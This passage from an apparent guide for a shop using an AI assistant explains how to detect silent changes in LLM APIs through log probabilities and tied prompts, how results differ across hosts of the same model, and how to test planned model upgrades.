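Text reveals only which token the model picked. The probabilities behind the choice contain much more information, and some suppliers return them as logarithms, or log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to build a much cheaper test:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Suppliers return between 5 and 20 of these.
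2. Repeat the request, for example every hour, to collect an earlier and a later sample. The values wobble even when the model stays the same, because of the rounding differences that make answers vary.
3. Average each candidate token's log probability within each sample. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Take the gap between the two averages for each token, ignore its sign, and average the gaps over all the tokens.
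5. Mix the replies from both samples, split them at random into two new groups and calculate the average gap again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one.

The last step is a permutation test. Suppose one token's probability falls from 50% to 45% and another's rises from 20% to 25%. Their log probabilities change by 0.11 and 0.22, an average gap of 0.16. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a gap at least that large, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed.

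A one-letter prompt can reveal a change in how a model answers questions about refunds. Retraining or compressing a model usually alters all of its weights, which affects its responses to nearly any prompt. In the researchers' trials, longer prompts worked only about 1% better.

They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models, with changes as slight as one extra training step. The detection score below is the chance that an altered copy produces a stronger signal than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume one reply to each prompt every hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

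| Method | Prompts | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 | 0.88 | $332 |

The gap between 0.92 and 0.88 is within the margin of error, so the clear advantage over the algebra questions is lower cost. All the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a light form of retraining that changes the weights very little.

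The low cost let the researchers check 189 endpoints from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with those from the day before and counted only large, abrupt shifts, in which the average log probability moved by at least 1, roughly a 2.7-fold change in a typical token's probability. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. The other three included one in xAI's Grok 4 and one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

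They found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. This is mildly reassuring, but they watched those endpoints for a combined total of only about seven years. By the rule of three, the result is still compatible with a large change on each endpoint every two or three years, and the strict threshold would miss small changes.

No supplier confirmed a specific change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One suspected change, at a host called Chutes, altered only the text of the tokens and not their probabilities. It was probably a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens.

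The method works only where the supplier returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, 23% of 710 working endpoints returned them. Suppliers can also make the method harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Detecting a change from text alone

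Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT in February 2026. It needs only the text of the reply, so it works even when the supplier hides the probabilities. It looks for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, because a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

A low temperature makes the method more sensitive when the leading tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose two tokens are tied and a change in the model raises one score by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51%, which would take thousands of replies to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to more than 99%, because the formula for token probabilities divides the scores by the temperature. If the scores aren't close to begin with, a low temperature hides the change, since the model picks the leading token every time, both before and after.

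To find tied prompts, the software sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 replies to each of five of these prompts. Later checks need only three replies per prompt. If a prompt that used to produce two different tokens now always produces one, the model has probably changed.

In trials on altered copies of nine small models, B3IT reached a detection score of 0.90 and cost about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67. Using log probabilities costs even less where they are available. The researchers found at least one tied prompt on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tried.

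They also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One was Together AI's redirected Mistral model, which shows that the method can catch a real swap. The other seven have no such direct confirmation.

### What to do after an alarm

These tests detect changes in the model's output but can't tell whether its answers have got worse. An alarm can come from an improvement to the model, or from a move to new chips that doesn't affect any refund answers. The shop should therefore respond to an alarm by running its own test set, which costs about $40 to grade. In the study of 189 endpoints, the average endpoint had 0.86 suspected changes a year. At that rate, the extra grading would cost the shop about $34 a year.

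The model test also helps narrow down the cause of a drop in answer quality, because it bypasses the shop's prompt, index and tools:

| Model test | Shop's fixed questions | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Scores fall | The supplier's change; try the same questions on another version or host |
| Alarm | Scores hold steady | Nothing urgent; record the date and watch the slices |
| No alarm | Scores fall | The shop's own index, prompt, settings and tools |

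The index rebuild would produce the last row, since the model itself hadn't changed.

But a model test that finds no change doesn't rule out a fault at the supplier. Chauvin and colleagues cite Anthropic's server faults of 2025 as a reason for such monitoring, yet one of them, a routing fault, at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. An hourly check would have reached a wrongly configured server about once every five days, and one odd reply among 24 barely changes their average. These tests work best when a change affects every request.

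### Different hosts of the same model

If the shop uses an open-weight model, it also has to choose a host, and hosts can give noticeably different results with the same weights. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, began measuring these differences after users complained that Kimi K2 used tools badly on other companies' servers. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service, and whether each call has the required format.

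In the results from November 2025, the share of correctly formed calls for one version of K2 ranged from 72% to 100%. A malformed call tends to cause an error, but a missing call may not. That version made 644 tool calls when hosted by Nebius and 1,274 on Moonshot's service. A shop's AI assistant that skips half its look-ups might guess a delivery date and then give the wrong answer about a return.

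A host's accuracy with one model is a poor guide to its accuracy with another. DeepInfra got 100% of calls right with that version of K2 and 87% with another, while AtlasCloud got 72% and 96%. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it benefits if they look bad. But it gave some of them perfect marks for format, and it published the code and half of the test requests so others can repeat the work.

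The causes are often mundane. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI attributes many of the odd scores users reported to wrong settings for temperature and similar options. Moonshot also recommends forcing the model's output into the required format, which some hosts don't do. When Willison looked into differing scores for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Microsoft confirmed that Azure had been running old software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort, whatever the customer had asked for.

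Artificial Analysis (2026) independently found the same kinds of problem. It runs each model on its own servers as a reference and compares hosts with it on tool use, hard science questions and long documents. On the tool-use test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference. On the science questions, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits on reply length scored half the reference or less because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference.

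Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the results as dated snapshots, because hosts can change their software at any time. The results can help the shop choose a host but can't replace its own checks. Price is also a poor guide, since the LessWrong post found that the most expensive host of one Llama model served a compressed copy, while a cheaper host served it at full precision.

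OpenRouter can send successive requests to different hosts, so if the shop tests its old prompt on Monday and its new one on Tuesday, it may be comparing two hosts without knowing it. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider* describes how this variation undermined published research. Arun Jose reported in 2025 that reasoning models sometimes produce illegible reasoning. When another researcher repeated the work, the legibility depended heavily on the host, and Jose agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results. The shop should therefore keep both the host and the model fixed, and log both with every reply.

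### Testing a planned upgrade

An announced upgrade is easier to handle, because the shop can run both models side by side. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva et al., 2025), an early tool for this, compared code written by a current model and its possible replacement. It checked whether the code worked, how fast it ran and whether it had faults such as duplicated passages. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at importing the libraries its code used. Code from GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, was up to 80% worse on running time than code from GPT-4o, which a test of correctness alone would have missed. These models are now old, but the shop can also check more than accuracy, such as reply length and how often the assistant passes a question to staff.

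*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that developers write down what the application requires of any model and block upgrades that don't meet those requirements. In the paper's example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, always produce correctly formatted output and commit no security violations. Each requirement has its own set of prompts, much like the shop's slices.

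One test ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and login code stayed stable from model to model, but structured output did not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in unrequested data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Changes like these can break the software around a model, as GPT-4's formatting marks did in 2023.

The researchers also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change by Anthropic. With so few runs, chance is at least as likely an explanation. A prompt that succeeds 80% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. They also used Claude's website, which showed no exact version and gave no control over settings. The study is useful as a list of things to test, but it can't show how often upgrades cause such problems.

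When a supplier announces a retirement, the shop should start testing on the first day of the notice period. If the new model passes, the test set, the unseen parallel run and the staged rollout take about a week. If it fails, the shop needs the rest of the 60 days to rewrite prompts and test again, or to find another supplier. The shop should also put all 500 test questions to the old model five times and save the 2,500 answers, because it can't rerun that model after the retirement to separate real losses from noise.
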